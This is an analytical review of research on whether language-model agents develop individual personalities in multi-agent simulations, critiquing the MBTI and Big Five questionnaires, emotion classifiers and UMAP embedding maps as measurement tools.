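### How one answer can change a letter

Agent 9's name and position could have this effect because the scores were so close to the cutoff between letters. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* reports that the agents' initial scores on the first three scales were around 50%. Agents 8 and 9 answered slightly differently on the thinking-feeling scale, and for Agent 9 the difference was enough to change the letter.

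In Pan and Zeng's results, a change in two answers changed half of one model's personality type. Bloom, an open model, scored 14 to 12 for sensing over intuition and 12 to 10 for judging over perceiving. When Pan and Zeng put three sample questions with answers into the prompt, one answer moved on each of these scales, making the scores 13–13 and 11–11. Their scoring counts those ties as intuition and perceiving, so Bloom went from ISTJ to INTP.

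By contrast, when Pan and Zeng instructed ChatGPT to play a role, its score on the first scale went from 12–9 for extraversion to 20–1 for introversion, a shift of eleven answers. This changed one letter of its MBTI type, as Bloom's single answer did. For the Tokyo agents, the size of the shift matters much more than the letter. An agent that went from 11–10 for introversion to 11–10 for extraversion would have changed only one answer, too few to call its personality newly outgoing.

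The team charts each agent's scores and notes that agents of the same type did not answer identically. From this it concludes that all the agents had acquired different personality traits. That standard is very easy to meet, because ten agents with different summaries in their prompts would probably disagree on at least one of 93 questions whatever the summaries were about. A better measure would compare how many answers differ between two agents with how many of one agent's answers change when its summary is reworded.

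The team also supports the initial result by saying that Pan and Zeng had found Llama 2 to be an INFJ too. But the INFJ in Pan and Zeng's study was OpenLlama7b-v2, a different model with a similar name, so the match is weak evidence about either model.

### Temperature alone can multiply types

If the number of personality types were a sign of individuality, a single model with no name, memory or other agents to interact with should produce few types. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) tested this indirectly in *Open Models, Closed Minds?*. They gave 12 open models a different MBTI questionnaire, from the website 16Personalities, which has 60 statements and seven possible answers ranging from "agree" to "disagree". They presented the statements one at a time in random order and repeated the whole test at temperatures of 0.01 and 0.7.

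At a temperature of 0.01, most models gave the same type nearly every time, usually ENFJ. All 12 models came out as judging types, so the ten Js on the Tokyo grid probably reflect a general tendency of language models rather than something specific to those agents. At 0.7, some models gave more varied results. Falcon, which had alternated between two types, produced 12 types, while Vicuna and SOLAR showed smaller increases. Even without interacting with other agents, Falcon produced more than twice as many types as the ten agents did after 100 steps.

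This does not explain the Tokyo result, however, because the effect depends on the model. Llama-2-7b-chat, which the Tokyo agents ran on, was one of the 12 models and stayed ENFJ at both temperatures. Random draws while answering do not seem to be enough to change its type, at least on that questionnaire, which leaves the text in the memory slot as the likeliest cause. La Cava and Tagarelli's finding also gives a second reason for caution about the letters, since the same model without any history was an ENFJ on one version of the test and an INFJ on the other.

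### Personality types without messages

The team also gave the agents the personality test in its second experiment, which varied the message range. At range 0 the agents exchanged no messages, so communication cannot explain any variety in their personality types.

ENTJ was the most common type at every range, including range 0, where agents could not exchange messages. More types appeared when they could, and the team takes this as evidence that communication increases the variety of personalities. The article presents these results as pie charts and gives no counts in its text. But types also varied at range 0, so contact at most added to differences on this test that arose without it.

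The team's reading has some support. At range 0, the 100 agents in ten runs are 100 separate cases. At range 25, all ten agents in a run read the same messages, which should tend to make them alike, yet more types appeared than at range 0.

The number of types is a poor measure of how much agents differ, because it depends on the rare types. If 91 of 100 agents are ENTJ and the other nine each have a different type, there are ten types, but two random agents differ only 17% of the time. If 50 are ENTJ and 50 are ISTJ, there are only two types, but two random agents differ 51% of the time. Messages may have added a few rare types without making typical agents less alike.

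The charts also pool all ten runs at each range, so the extra types could come from differences between runs, each with its own shared story, rather than between agents within a run. The team could check this with its existing data by calculating the chance that two agents *from the same run* differ in type, and comparing that chance at range 0 with the other ranges.

Even a clear increase would not show that interaction caused it. Agents that receive messages have more to summarize, so their memories probably contain more varied text. Sending solitary agents old messages from an unrelated run would show whether the extra text alone produces the same increase.

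### Leaders and followers

The two most common types at the end of the first run were ISTJ, with four agents, and ENTJ, with three. In popular descriptions of the MBTI, the ISTJ is an "inspector" who is modest, practical, loyal and orderly, and the ENTJ is a "commander" who is outspoken and good at organizing. Takata and colleagues suggest that the agents may have taken on follower-like and leader-like roles within the group.

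The agents' circumstances do not fit this. Two of the three commanders, Agents 3 and 7, never had another agent in range. They could not have led a group, because no other agent ever received a message from them. The third, Agent 8, spent the first part of the run alone.

The agents that did propose to lead had other types. In its final memory, Agent 0 offers to lead the investigation of the trees and puts Agent 2 in charge of investigating a design near the center of the field. Agent 2 had also proposed, at step 19, that the agents take turns leading. The test classified Agent 0 as an ESFJ and Agent 2 as an ISTJ, supposedly a follower's type. This is only one agent's summary and one message, but it is the only printed evidence on whether the types match who offered to lead, and it suggests they don't.

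The ENTJ result doesn't need a social explanation either. ENTJ was the most common type among agents without messages, and Pan and Zeng also found it for ChatGPT outside any simulation. The test may simply tend to classify a chat model as ENTJ when its prompt describes a plan or a task. If so, it is odd but not very surprising that the two agents with nobody to talk to were both classified as ENTJ.

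This model's test result is also weak evidence of the character described in its prompt. La Cava and Tagarelli told each of their models that it was a human with a particular MBTI type and described that type's traits at length. Llama-2-7b-chat matched the assigned type in 6% of tests at a temperature of 0.01 and 10% at 0.7. A model that always gave the same type would match one time in 16, or about 6%. If a full description of a commander does not reliably make this model score as ENTJ, an ENTJ score is poor evidence that the agent's summary had made it a leader.

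The team reports no check of the roles against the agents' behavior, although its records would allow several. A leader's proposals should appear in other agents' later messages more often than a follower's do, and other agents should move toward the leader more often than the leader moves toward them. Two of the run's three ENTJs were always alone, so only Agent 8 could have passed such a test.

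## Later simulations and dialogues without assigned personas

In the Tokyo team's next simulation, one agent's social role was visible in its actions, not only in its test scores. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* describes 20 agents living around a bar that becomes unpleasant when it is too crowded. Agent 18 appeared to leave the bar for the sake of the others.

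The setting comes from a puzzle that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. People decide independently whether to go to a bar that they enjoy only when it isn't crowded. If they all reason alike, they all go or all stay home, so identical people do badly unless something makes them act differently. Since a good outcome requires some agents to be inside and others outside, that split doesn't show that they have different characters.

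### Twenty clones and a bar

All 20 agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7 for 1,000 steps. The bar was a 10 × 10 block in the middle of a grid the same size as before. Agents could message each other over the same range as in the first grid run, but not between the inside and outside of the bar. When 12 or more agents were in the bar, those inside were told in their prompts that it was uncomfortable because of crowding. Those outside were told only that they were outside.

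No prompt contained a goal or a persona. At each step, the model gave a move, a message and a new memory in a single answer. The message and the memory were each limited to 280 characters, or about 50 words, much less than the agents on the earlier grid had for their summaries. The agents in this simulation also rewrote their memories 1,000 times, compared with 100 on the earlier grid.

Most of the agents walked to the bar although nothing in the prompt told them to. The team attributes this to what the model learned about bars in training. For comparison, it replaced the word "bar" with "library" and left everything else the same. Agents going to the bar formed groups before it filled up, while those going to the library tended to enter one by one. The word "together" was prominent in messages about the bar but not in those about the library. Changing one noun changed how the whole group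 socialized, so the agents already shared much of their culture before they met.

An agent's messages also depended on where it was. Agents walking to the bar alone invited others to join them, agents in a group outside wrote about waiting for more company, and agents inside wrote about the good atmosphere. The same agent wrote all three kinds of message at different steps, which the team interprets as adaptation to the situation rather than a fixed role. That interpretation seems right, but such adaptation is evidence against individuality, as is most of the staying in place on the earlier grid.

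### Individuals in one run, averages in ten

The team repeated the simulation to make ten runs, but used them mainly to check how the group behaved:

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Some agents never entered the bar | One run |
| Agent 18 left to make room for others | One run |
| Memories looked more distinct than messages | One run |
| Agents gathered before the bar became crowded | Ten runs |
| Attendance settled slightly above 12 | Ten runs |
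| Agents that had been inside longer were less likely to leave | Ten runs |
| Fewer agents left around the time of the first hashtag | Ten runs |

The team suggests that the agents that never entered had formed a group outside and were waiting for others. If so, the difference would be between groups as much as between individuals, as on the earlier grid. In all ten runs several agents were outside at any given moment, but the count doesn't show whether they were the same agents throughout.

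One result from the ten runs may hint at lasting differences, a possibility the team does not discuss. Agents outside the bar stayed put in 39.0% of their actions when it was not crowded and in 81.2% when it was. The team interprets the increase as agents waiting for the crowd to thin out, but agents outside could not directly tell whether the bar was crowded. An agent that had just left might remember the crowd or mention it to others, which could account for part of the increase.

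Alternatively, the agents still outside late in the run may have been the ones that tended to stand still. If 12 of the 20 agents stay put 12% of the time and the other eight do so 80% of the time, the average is 39% while all of them are outside. Once the 12 more mobile agents have gone in, the average among the rest is 80%, although no agent has changed its habits. I made up these proportions to match the reported figures, but they show that the pooled percentages are as consistent with lasting differences between agents as with waiting.

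The evidence from the agents' memories is weaker. The team again mapped embeddings of the texts. The messages formed three clusters, while the memories looked more individual. But the map is colored by simulation step, not by agent, so it doesn't show whether one agent's memories lie close together.

Agent 18 wrote that it would move to (6, 0), just outside the bar, to create more space. The team calls this behavior altruistic and consistent, and contrasts it with that of most agents, which pursued their own enjoyment. But leaving was common, so Agent 18 stood out mostly for the reason it gave. Over the ten runs, agents inside stayed put in 76.5% of their actions when the bar was comfortable and in only 42.4% when it was crowded. An agent whose prompt describes its surroundings as uncomfortable also has a selfish reason to leave.

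Picking the most generous of 20 agents afterwards also makes a chance difference look like a role. If each agent had ten opportunities to leave and took each with a probability of 30%, the average agent would leave three times, but the chance that at least one of the 20 left six times or more would still be 62%. The team does not report how often each agent left. In an additional run with different starting positions, whole subgroups left the bar after discussing it, so more than one agent made room for others.

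The ten-run analysis that comes closest to examining individual differences covers the agents inside the bar when it first became crowded. Those that stayed for the next 50 steps had already been there significantly longer than those that left. The team calls this inertia, meaning that an agent's own past influences its choices. The agents' positions could also explain the result. An agent that has just arrived is near the edge and can leave in one step, while an agent in the middle has to take about five steps in the same direction.

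The team concludes that individuality arises from communication between agents and is not simply an artifact of the prompt. But it reports no runs in which the agents couldn't communicate, so the bar study can't separate the effects of communication from those of the prompt.

### Agents with a list of needs

The desire to visit a bar came from the model's training. A team at Japan's University of Electro-Communications, led by the graduate student Masatoshi Fujiyama, studied agents whose decisions followed human needs. At a Japanese conference in May 2025, Fujiyama, Orihara and colleagues presented *環境との相互作用によるLLMエージェントの継続的な個性創発* (roughly, "Continuous emergence of individuality in LLM agents through interaction with the environment"), a paper on a simulation in which agents with no preset task lived in an environment where only some survived.

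Most of the agents formed clusters, but some ended up isolated. Survival rates, the direction of the agents' messages and changes in their personalities all differed between clustered and isolated agents. Clustering did not necessarily cause these differences. An agent may become isolated because of what it says, for example. If the team tested only the agents still alive at the end, the personality differences could also partly reflect which agents survived.

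The conference abstract doesn't give the model, the number of agents, or any statistics. The fuller account is probably Ohsuga (2025), *Personality Emergence in LLM Agents Reflecting Needs through interaction with the environment*, from an engineering conference in August 2025. Akihiko Ohsuga is one of Fujiyama's coauthors on the Japanese abstract, and the title matches the later news reports.

Some of those reports confused Fujiyama's study with the University of Tokyo's grid study. In January 2026, Live Science's *AI can develop 'personality' spontaneously with minimal prompting, research shows* described Fujiyama's study but said it was published in *Entropy* on December 13, 2024. The article cited the grid study, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, which has different authors and uses Myers-Briggs types rather than agents with needs. Daily News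 Hungary's *Will AI personality ever be real?* repeated the mistake.

The needs come from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which runs from physiological needs through safety, social contact and esteem to self-actualization. Live Science reports that the researchers gave the agents psychological tests and hypothetical scenarios, and found varied opinions and behavior. It also says Fujiyama believes that needs-driven decisions, rather than assigned roles, encourage humanlike personalities. This implies that the agents used the needs in making decisions, but Daily News Hungary describes the hierarchy as the basis for evaluating the agents' answers.

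If every agent had the same list of needs, the agents still started out identical, because a shared instruction, like the description of the bar, could not make one agent more sociable than another. But they would not have been blank, because the experimenters would have given them a human set of motives and, with it, the ways in which they could come to differ.

For example, suppose an agent looks for company only once it has enough food. An agent that starts near food will soon turn to its neighbors, while one that starts far away will keep searching. One will look sociable and the other solitary, but both follow the same rule, and swapping their positions would swap their behavior. If the researchers then sort the agents' answers by the same five needs, they will probably find that the agents emphasize different ones. These differences could still become individuality if the agents kept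 their habits after food became plentiful for both.

Live Science also asked two computer scientists for comment. Peter Norvig thought Maslow's needs suited language models reasonably well, because stories about human interaction in the training data express such needs well. Chetan Jaiswal of Quinnipiac University said "It's not really a personality like humans have", and called it an easily modified profile created from training data. But identical agents share their training, so training can't explain why one differs from another.

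### Agents that chose their partners

Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, let ten agents choose their partners, whereas agents on the Tokyo grids heard from whoever was nearby. The ten agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and took part in a "cocktail party" of 30 rounds, without roles, relationships or goals. In each round they sent invitations, accepted or declined the ones they received, and talked in pairs until one agent left.

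To see whether agents developed preferences, the researchers divided the number of different partners an agent had talked to by its number of conversations, over a moving window of ten rounds. Ten conversations with five partners would give 0.5. Agents increasingly returned to partners they already knew. The average ratio fell by about 0.006 per round, or 0.12 between the first full window and the last, and the same ratio for invitations fell by 0.010 per round.

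Part of the first decline could have come from agents talking more often as the party went on, rather than from a preference for familiar partners. An agent that picks at random among nine others will have a ratio of about 0.80 after five conversations but 0.62 after ten, because repeats become more likely.

Lai and colleagues then looked at what the pairs talked about. They called a pair "tight" if it had more than five conversations over the 30 rounds, and "loose" otherwise. They converted the conversations into embeddings and measured how far each pair's conversations were from the average of all conversations in the same window. The distance grew by 0.002 per round for tight pairs, which were developing subjects of their own, and shrank by 0.001 for loose pairs, whose conversations were becoming more alike.

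The divergence here was between pairs' conversations rather than between individual agents. Two close partners who talk about the same unusual subject have become different from the rest of the party but probably more like each other. The gap between tight and loose pairs could also have a more ordinary explanation. First conversations tend to consist of introductions, which are much the same for everyone, whereas a sixth conversation can take up details from the previous five.

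The trends were statistically significant. For tight pairs p was 0.017, meaning that if there were no real trend, one at least this strong would arise by chance 1.7% of the time. But consecutive windows share nine of their ten rounds, so unless the analysis allowed for the overlap, the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. A repeat with Claude 3 Opus gave consistent results. Thirty rounds is still a short time, and a 2026 study by some of the same authors, on semantic collapse (a narrowing of what agents talk about), is more relevant to whether such differences last.

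When Lai and colleagues ran the party simulation on Google's Gemini Pro, some agents mixed languages. One English sentence about the future of language models ended with the Chinese phrase for "full of hope". The researchers compare this to a pidgin or creole, but those are languages that a community shares, and a model trained on many languages could produce such a sentence by accident.

### Variety without a history

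After the party, the agents had to build sentences of at most 40 words from seven unrelated words. Lai and colleagues compared pairs that the agents had chosen themselves, pairs that the researchers had made from the most distant members of the group, and a single agent that answered the same question repeatedly. The single agent gives an estimate of how much variety comes from random sampling alone, which the other studies in this section lack:

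| Who wrote the sentences | Variance of the embeddings | Valid sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, asked repeatedly | 0.078 | 82% |
| Self-chosen pairs | 0.091 | 95% |
| Pairs of distant agents | 0.110 | 93% |

One agent without any social history produced 86% as much variance as the self-chosen pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.254). This comparison somewhat favors the single agent, because the researchers excluded duplicate sentences before measuring the variance. However, the pairs of distant agents wrote significantly more varied sentences than the single agent. This suggests that combining two different histories adds variety, although having two agents write together instead of one may also help.

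The agents also played a cooperation game. Each of two players received $100 and chose how much to put into a shared pot, which grew by 30% before the players split it equally. Each dollar contributed returned only 65 cents to the contributor, so a selfish player would give nothing, but the pair earned the most if both gave everything. Agents that had not been at the party contributed $72.50 on average. Agents 1 and 10, which had often talked there, averaged $87.80, while Agents 1 and 6, which had never talked to each other, averaged $97.

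Lai and colleagues suggest that "agent-specific personalities" may explain the gap between the two pairs. Agent 1 was in both pairs and contributed the full $100 in each before it met a hostile player. If the averages come from the same games, Agent 10 gave about $75.50 and Agent 6 about $94. Agent 10 may have been less generous than Agent 6, but it may also have behaved differently because its partner was familiar.

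A later part of the experiment gives some support to the second explanation. After playing against an agent that contributed nothing, Agent 1 gave an average of $79.75 when its next partner was Agent 10 and $86.75 when its next partner was Agent 6. The $7 gap may be due to chance, but it can't be due to a difference in personality between contributors, because Agent 1 was the contributor both times.

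## Whether questionnaires, emotion classifiers and text embeddings measure personality in language models

The evidence for personality in these agents comes from three kinds of instrument, none of which was designed to measure personality in language models. Psychologists wrote the questionnaires for people, the emotion classifier was trained on tweets, and engineers built text embeddings to find sentences with similar meanings.

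An instrument is reliable if it gives the same answer on a retest and after a change of wording, and valid if its score predicts behavior. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg for everyone is perfectly reliable but has no validity.

Repeating a test proves little about a language model, because at a temperature of zero the same prompt gives the same answers every time. A useful retest has to change something that shouldn't affect the answers, such as the order of the questions.

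### Agreeing with opposite statements

Many questionnaires contain opposing statements. Someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) checked whether three chat models answer such statements consistently on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, which scores extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism (roughly, proneness to worry).

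The "agree bias" score is 0 for a respondent who answers opposite statements consistently and 4 for one who strongly agrees with everything. About a million people averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which is high but within the human range. GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 chat model scored 1.5, which is very rare in people.

The Tokyo agents ran on a smaller Llama 2 and chose between options A and B, so a tendency to agree with statements could not affect their answers. But a model can also favor one letter over the other. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposes "option-order symmetry" as a condition of reliability, meaning that swapping the two options should not change which one the model picks. If half the questions on a scale list the extravert's answer first, a model that always picks A will score 50% on that scale. The agents started near 50% on three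 of their four scales, which could reflect a moderate temperament or a model that was mostly responding to the letters.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two possibilities with a simple model of an answer:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and b is the bias toward one end of the scale. The sign k is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one. The trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of statement in opposite directions, while the bias pushes both the same way. If F is a respondent's average answer to the ordinary statements and R the average answer to the reversed ones, then θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m. Two invented respondents on a five-point extraversion scale, with a midpoint of 3, show the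 difference:

| Respondent | F | R | Trait θ | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A questionnaire with only ordinary statements would give both respondents a 4.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five test to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Among people, answers to forward-keyed statements (F) and reverse-keyed statements (R) had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait, as expected if traits drive the answers. Among models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. If ρ is the correlation, the bias toward answering both kinds of statement alike accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents. For neuroticism, that is 84% for models (ρ = 0.68) and 9% for people (ρ = −0.82). Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 statements.

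The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but their average bias was still about two and a half times the average person's across the instruments that allowed the comparison. Choice tasks, such as picking between lotteries, had the same problem as questionnaires.

These findings concern differences between models, so they apply to clones only indirectly. A fixed bias is the same in every clone and cancels out when we compare them. The bias can create differences between clones only if it depends on the text in the prompt. Meyer and colleagues did not test this, but it seems quite possible. For example, an agent whose memory is full of accepted proposals might agree more readily with any statement. Computing θ and b separately for each agent would show whether its personality had changed or only its readiness to agree.

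Questionnaires may also not be sensitive enough. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) selected the Big Five questionnaire that best suited language models and gave it to 244 of them. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits were so strongly correlated (0.92 or more) that they were practically one. Perhaps chat models really are that similar, since their developers train them toward the same agreeable manner. Either way, the test barely distinguished 244 different models, so it seems poorly suited to finding differences among ten copies of the same model.

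### Question order, wording and conversation history

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of how these scores change, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They collected more than two million answers from open models, mostly at a temperature of zero, while varying one thing at a time. For example, they put the questions in 250 different orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question.

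Changing only the order of the questions changed the answers. Larger models answered more consistently, but even in those with over 400 billion parameters, the answers had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Paraphrasing the questions added variation in models with more than 50 billion parameters, but not significantly in smaller ones. Rewriting human-sounding items to suit a chatbot, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", did not make the answers more stable.

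This variation matters less in longer tests, because a trait score averages the answers to several questions. If the errors are independent, a standard deviation of 0.3 per question shrinks to 0.3/√9 = 0.1 with nine questions per trait, as in the 44-item questionnaire that Tosato and colleagues used. With two questions per trait, as in the ten-item version, it shrinks to 0.21. The errors are probably not fully independent, since one change of order affects many answers, so the actual standard deviations are probably larger.

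Conversation history is more relevant to agents with memories. When Tosato and colleagues left the earlier questions and answers in the prompt, answers became much more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion weights and less variable in the four larger ones. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues report that history made seven models' answers more consistent.

These results may be less contradictory than they look. A model with its earlier answers in context tends to give later answers consistent with them. If the first few answers differ at the next sitting, the rest may shift to match. Each sitting would then look like a different but consistent character, and an experimenter who tested ten clones once each could easily mistake this variation between sittings for individuality.

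The Tokyo agents' model has only 7 billion weights, and earlier text in the prompt disturbed answers most in models of about that size. Its family, Llama 2, also did badly in *Stick to your Role!* (2024), a study of expressed values. The researchers had models play a set of characters, let each character talk about various subjects, and measured whether the characters kept their ranking on each value from one conversation to the next, which is close to what individuality requires. Llama 2 and Phi models were less stable than the Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families, and every model was less stable than people. The characters had written descriptions to keep them consistent, which persona-free agents lack.

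Software that runs a model as an agent may add more instability. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that scores were consistent over five trials under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt placed the system in a particular location or event. The shifts were limited in models run without an agent framework. With the AutoGen framework, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points on the benchmark's scale in several locations. With the CAMEL framework, conscientiousness and extraversion usually fell by 4 to 6 points.

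### Whether the scores predict behavior

A stable score would still need to be linked to the agent's behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, and several behavioral tasks. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over in a game where bad cards deducted points. Other tasks measured stereotyped word associations, how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed.

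About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. When models were told to be agreeable, their self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but in the main comparison they gave in to users no more often than before.

The design resembles a test of clones, because it compared answers from the same model under different temperatures, random draws and general instructions. Its weakness is that such small changes may barely affect a model's character. If so, the questionnaire has little real variation to predict, and we should expect weak links. The experiment with the agreeable persona doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence.

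Broad traits predict single actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In a follow-up, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about the particular behavior, for example whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game. Big Five scores again predicted nothing. The specific questions worked much better, especially when the model answered them in the same conversation as the task:

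| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to a user | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The relationship reversed on the remaining task, where models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them, with a correlation of about −0.6 in both settings.

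The correlation collapses in the second row because the models' behavior changed once the self-report was no longer in the prompt, even though their self-reports were similar in both settings. The apparent disposition was an effect of text the model had just read. With all tasks combined, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Assigning personas made self-reports steadier but did not restore the correlation for any of the other nine.

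An agent's memory goes into every prompt, so it could link test answers to behavior, as the shared conversation did here. If a memory contains the sentence "I prefer to explore alone", both the agent's test answers and its moves may follow it. A questionnaire could then predict behavior for as long as that sentence stays in the memory when it is rewritten. However, the one published Tokyo memory is mostly about the group's plans and contains little self-description.

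Replacing human questionnaires with one designed for language models does not obviously help. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) built a 300-item test around things language models do, rather than human traits, and gave it to 25 models. The scores still failed to predict behavior.

A questionnaire may show differences where behavior is the same, and it may also miss changes in behavior that observers notice. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-reports of models with strongly marked personas changed by an average of only 0.20 points between turns 6 and 18 of a conversation. But observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed those personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt presented the persona.

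### A study that found valid scores

The main opposing evidence comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues studied 18 models and concluded that some, mainly large ones trained to follow instructions, gave reliable and valid personality scores.

Its procedure avoided several of the problems above. The researchers put each question in a separate prompt, so question order could not affect the answers. They combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing the question and five ways of presenting the answers, which made 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The biographies contained everyday facts, such as a favorite food or a job in an animal shelter. The researchers then checked whether each respondent's answers on a given trait were consistent, and whether two Big Five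 questionnaires gave that respondent similar scores.

For the best models, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires were strongly correlated, with an average of 0.90 for GPT-4o. The researchers also required same-trait correlations to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average, to check that the questionnaires weren't just measuring one general tendency. GPT-4o passed with a margin of 0.48. Llama-2-7b-chat, the model used for the Tokyo agents, had a same-trait correlation of 0.59 and a margin of only 0.15. On average, its score for a trait on one questionnaire was nearly as closely related to its scores for other traits on the second questionnaire as to its score for the same trait.

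These results are compatible with the negative ones because the studies compared different things. Meyer and colleagues compared models in their default state, with no biography, and found mostly response bias. Serapio-García and colleagues compared 1,250 versions of one model, prompted using 50 different biographies. A questionnaire can detect differences between descriptions in a prompt even if it detects little about the models themselves.

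The two sides also tested validity differently. Serapio-García and colleagues mainly compared personality scores with scores on other questionnaires, for example agreeableness with aggression. A model that has learned that kind people are rarely aggressive can pass such a test without behaving kindly. In the study's one behavioral check, models with assigned personality levels wrote social media posts that reflected those levels. Han and colleagues looked at choices in tasks, which personas affected only weakly. A persona may well affect a model's writing more than its choices.

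Because it uses biographies, this study is the closest of all to the situation of clones with different memories. It gives the Tokyo hypothesis some support, since it shows that text about a life can produce a coherent set of answers. But it also sets a baseline for comparison. If facts like a fondness for mushroom ravioli spread the scores out, memories from a simulation would have to spread them further, or more consistently, before we could conclude that social life had formed a character.

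### Turning a score into a letter

The Myers-Briggs test has the added problem of reducing each continuous score to one of two letters. A person at 51% on the extraversion scale gets the same letter as one at 95%, and a different letter from one at 49%. This matters because most people score near the cutoff rather than falling into two separate groups.

The psychologist David Pittenger pointed this out in a 1993 critique of the test. He also reported that about half of the people who retake the test after five weeks get a different type.

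That sounds like a very poor test, but the scores underneath can be fairly good. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, the cutoff is in the middle, and the correlation between the first and second test is r. The chance of getting the same letter twice on one scale is then

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With a test-retest correlation of r = 0.88, which is high for a personality test, the chance of keeping the same letter on one scale is 0.84. If the four scales are independent, the chance of keeping all four letters is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. At r = 0.8 it is 40%. Much of the instability in people's types therefore comes from converting scores into letters, and researchers can avoid it by reporting the scores.

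On the same assumptions, about 12% of people would change two or more letters in five weeks, whereas all ten Tokyo agents changed at least two in 100 steps. Human retest error is therefore too small to explain the agents' results, although people are a questionable benchmark for a model whose scores started so close to the cutoffs.

### An emotion classifier trained on tweets

Takata and colleagues measured emotion with a public model called BERT-base-uncased-emotion. Its six categories come from a collection of English tweets that Elvis Saravia and colleagues published in 2018. Saravia's team searched for hashtags that express feelings and used the hashtag at the end of each tweet as its label, rather than having people read and label the tweets. The classifier matches these labels on about 94% of tweets outside its training data.

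The classifier always gives the same message the same scores, but its accuracy on the agents' messages is unknown. It was trained on short, mostly first-person statements, many of which contain the word "feel", whereas an agent's message might be a long proposal to search a field. "We should avoid potential dangers" contains a word associated with fear, but it could come from a bold agent making a sensible plan.

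The classifier also has no neutral category, so it assigns an emotion even to a message that contains only coordinates. Its six scores always add up to 1, so if joy falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the other five must rise by a total of 0.5. The Tokyo finding that joy fell and fear rose at the same moments for Agents 0 and 1 is therefore largely a single observation. The only additional information is that fear rose rather than, say, sadness.

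The emotion classifier was trained on texts labeled by their hashtags, with the hashtags removed so that it couldn't predict the label from them. It therefore treats a hashtag in an agent's message, such as "#cooperation", as a symbol followed by an ordinary word. The effect on the scores is unpredictable but similar for every agent that uses the tag. Agents 0 and 1 shared three hashtags for part of the run, which could have made their emotion scores more alike even if the rest of their messages differed. Deleting the hashtags and scoring the messages again would take minutes and show whether this happened.

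The classifier roughly detects whether a message contains cheerful or worried language, but a fair comparison between agents would require them all to write about the same thing.

### How a map of texts can mislead

The Tokyo team turned memories and messages into embeddings with Sentence-BERT. An embedding typically has several hundred numbers, too many to plot directly, so the team used UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) to reduce the embeddings to two dimensions.

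UMAP begins by finding each text's nearest neighbors, 15 of them by default, and linking the text to them. The strength of a link is

w = exp(−(d − ρ)/σ)

where d is the distance to the neighbor and ρ is the distance to the closest neighbor. UMAP chooses σ separately for each text so that the strengths add up to a fixed total. It then places all the texts on a flat surface and moves them around, pulling linked texts together and pushing others apart, until the picture matches the links as well as it can.

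Because ρ and σ adjust to each text's surroundings, the links lose track of how different the texts are. Here are two invented texts with three neighbors each:

| | Distances to neighbors | Link strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a crowded region | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 | 1, 0.41, 0.17 |
| Text in a sparse region | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 1, 0.41, 0.17 |

The second text is five times as far from its neighbors as the first is, but the two have identical links, so UMAP tends to draw their regions at the same density. A cluster's size on the map therefore doesn't show how varied its texts are, and the gap between two clusters is a poor guide to how much they differ. Changing the random start or the number of neighbors can also rearrange the map.

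The finding that the agents' memories were spread out while their messages formed a few clusters may partly reflect how UMAP works. Each memory was a rewrite of the same agent's previous memory, so its nearest neighbors were probably that agent's memories from adjacent steps. With 15 neighbors, UMAP could link each agent's 100 memories into a separate chain and place the chains apart, even if all ten agents' memories were fairly similar. The maps would then show only that each agent kept its own notes, which was already clear from the program.

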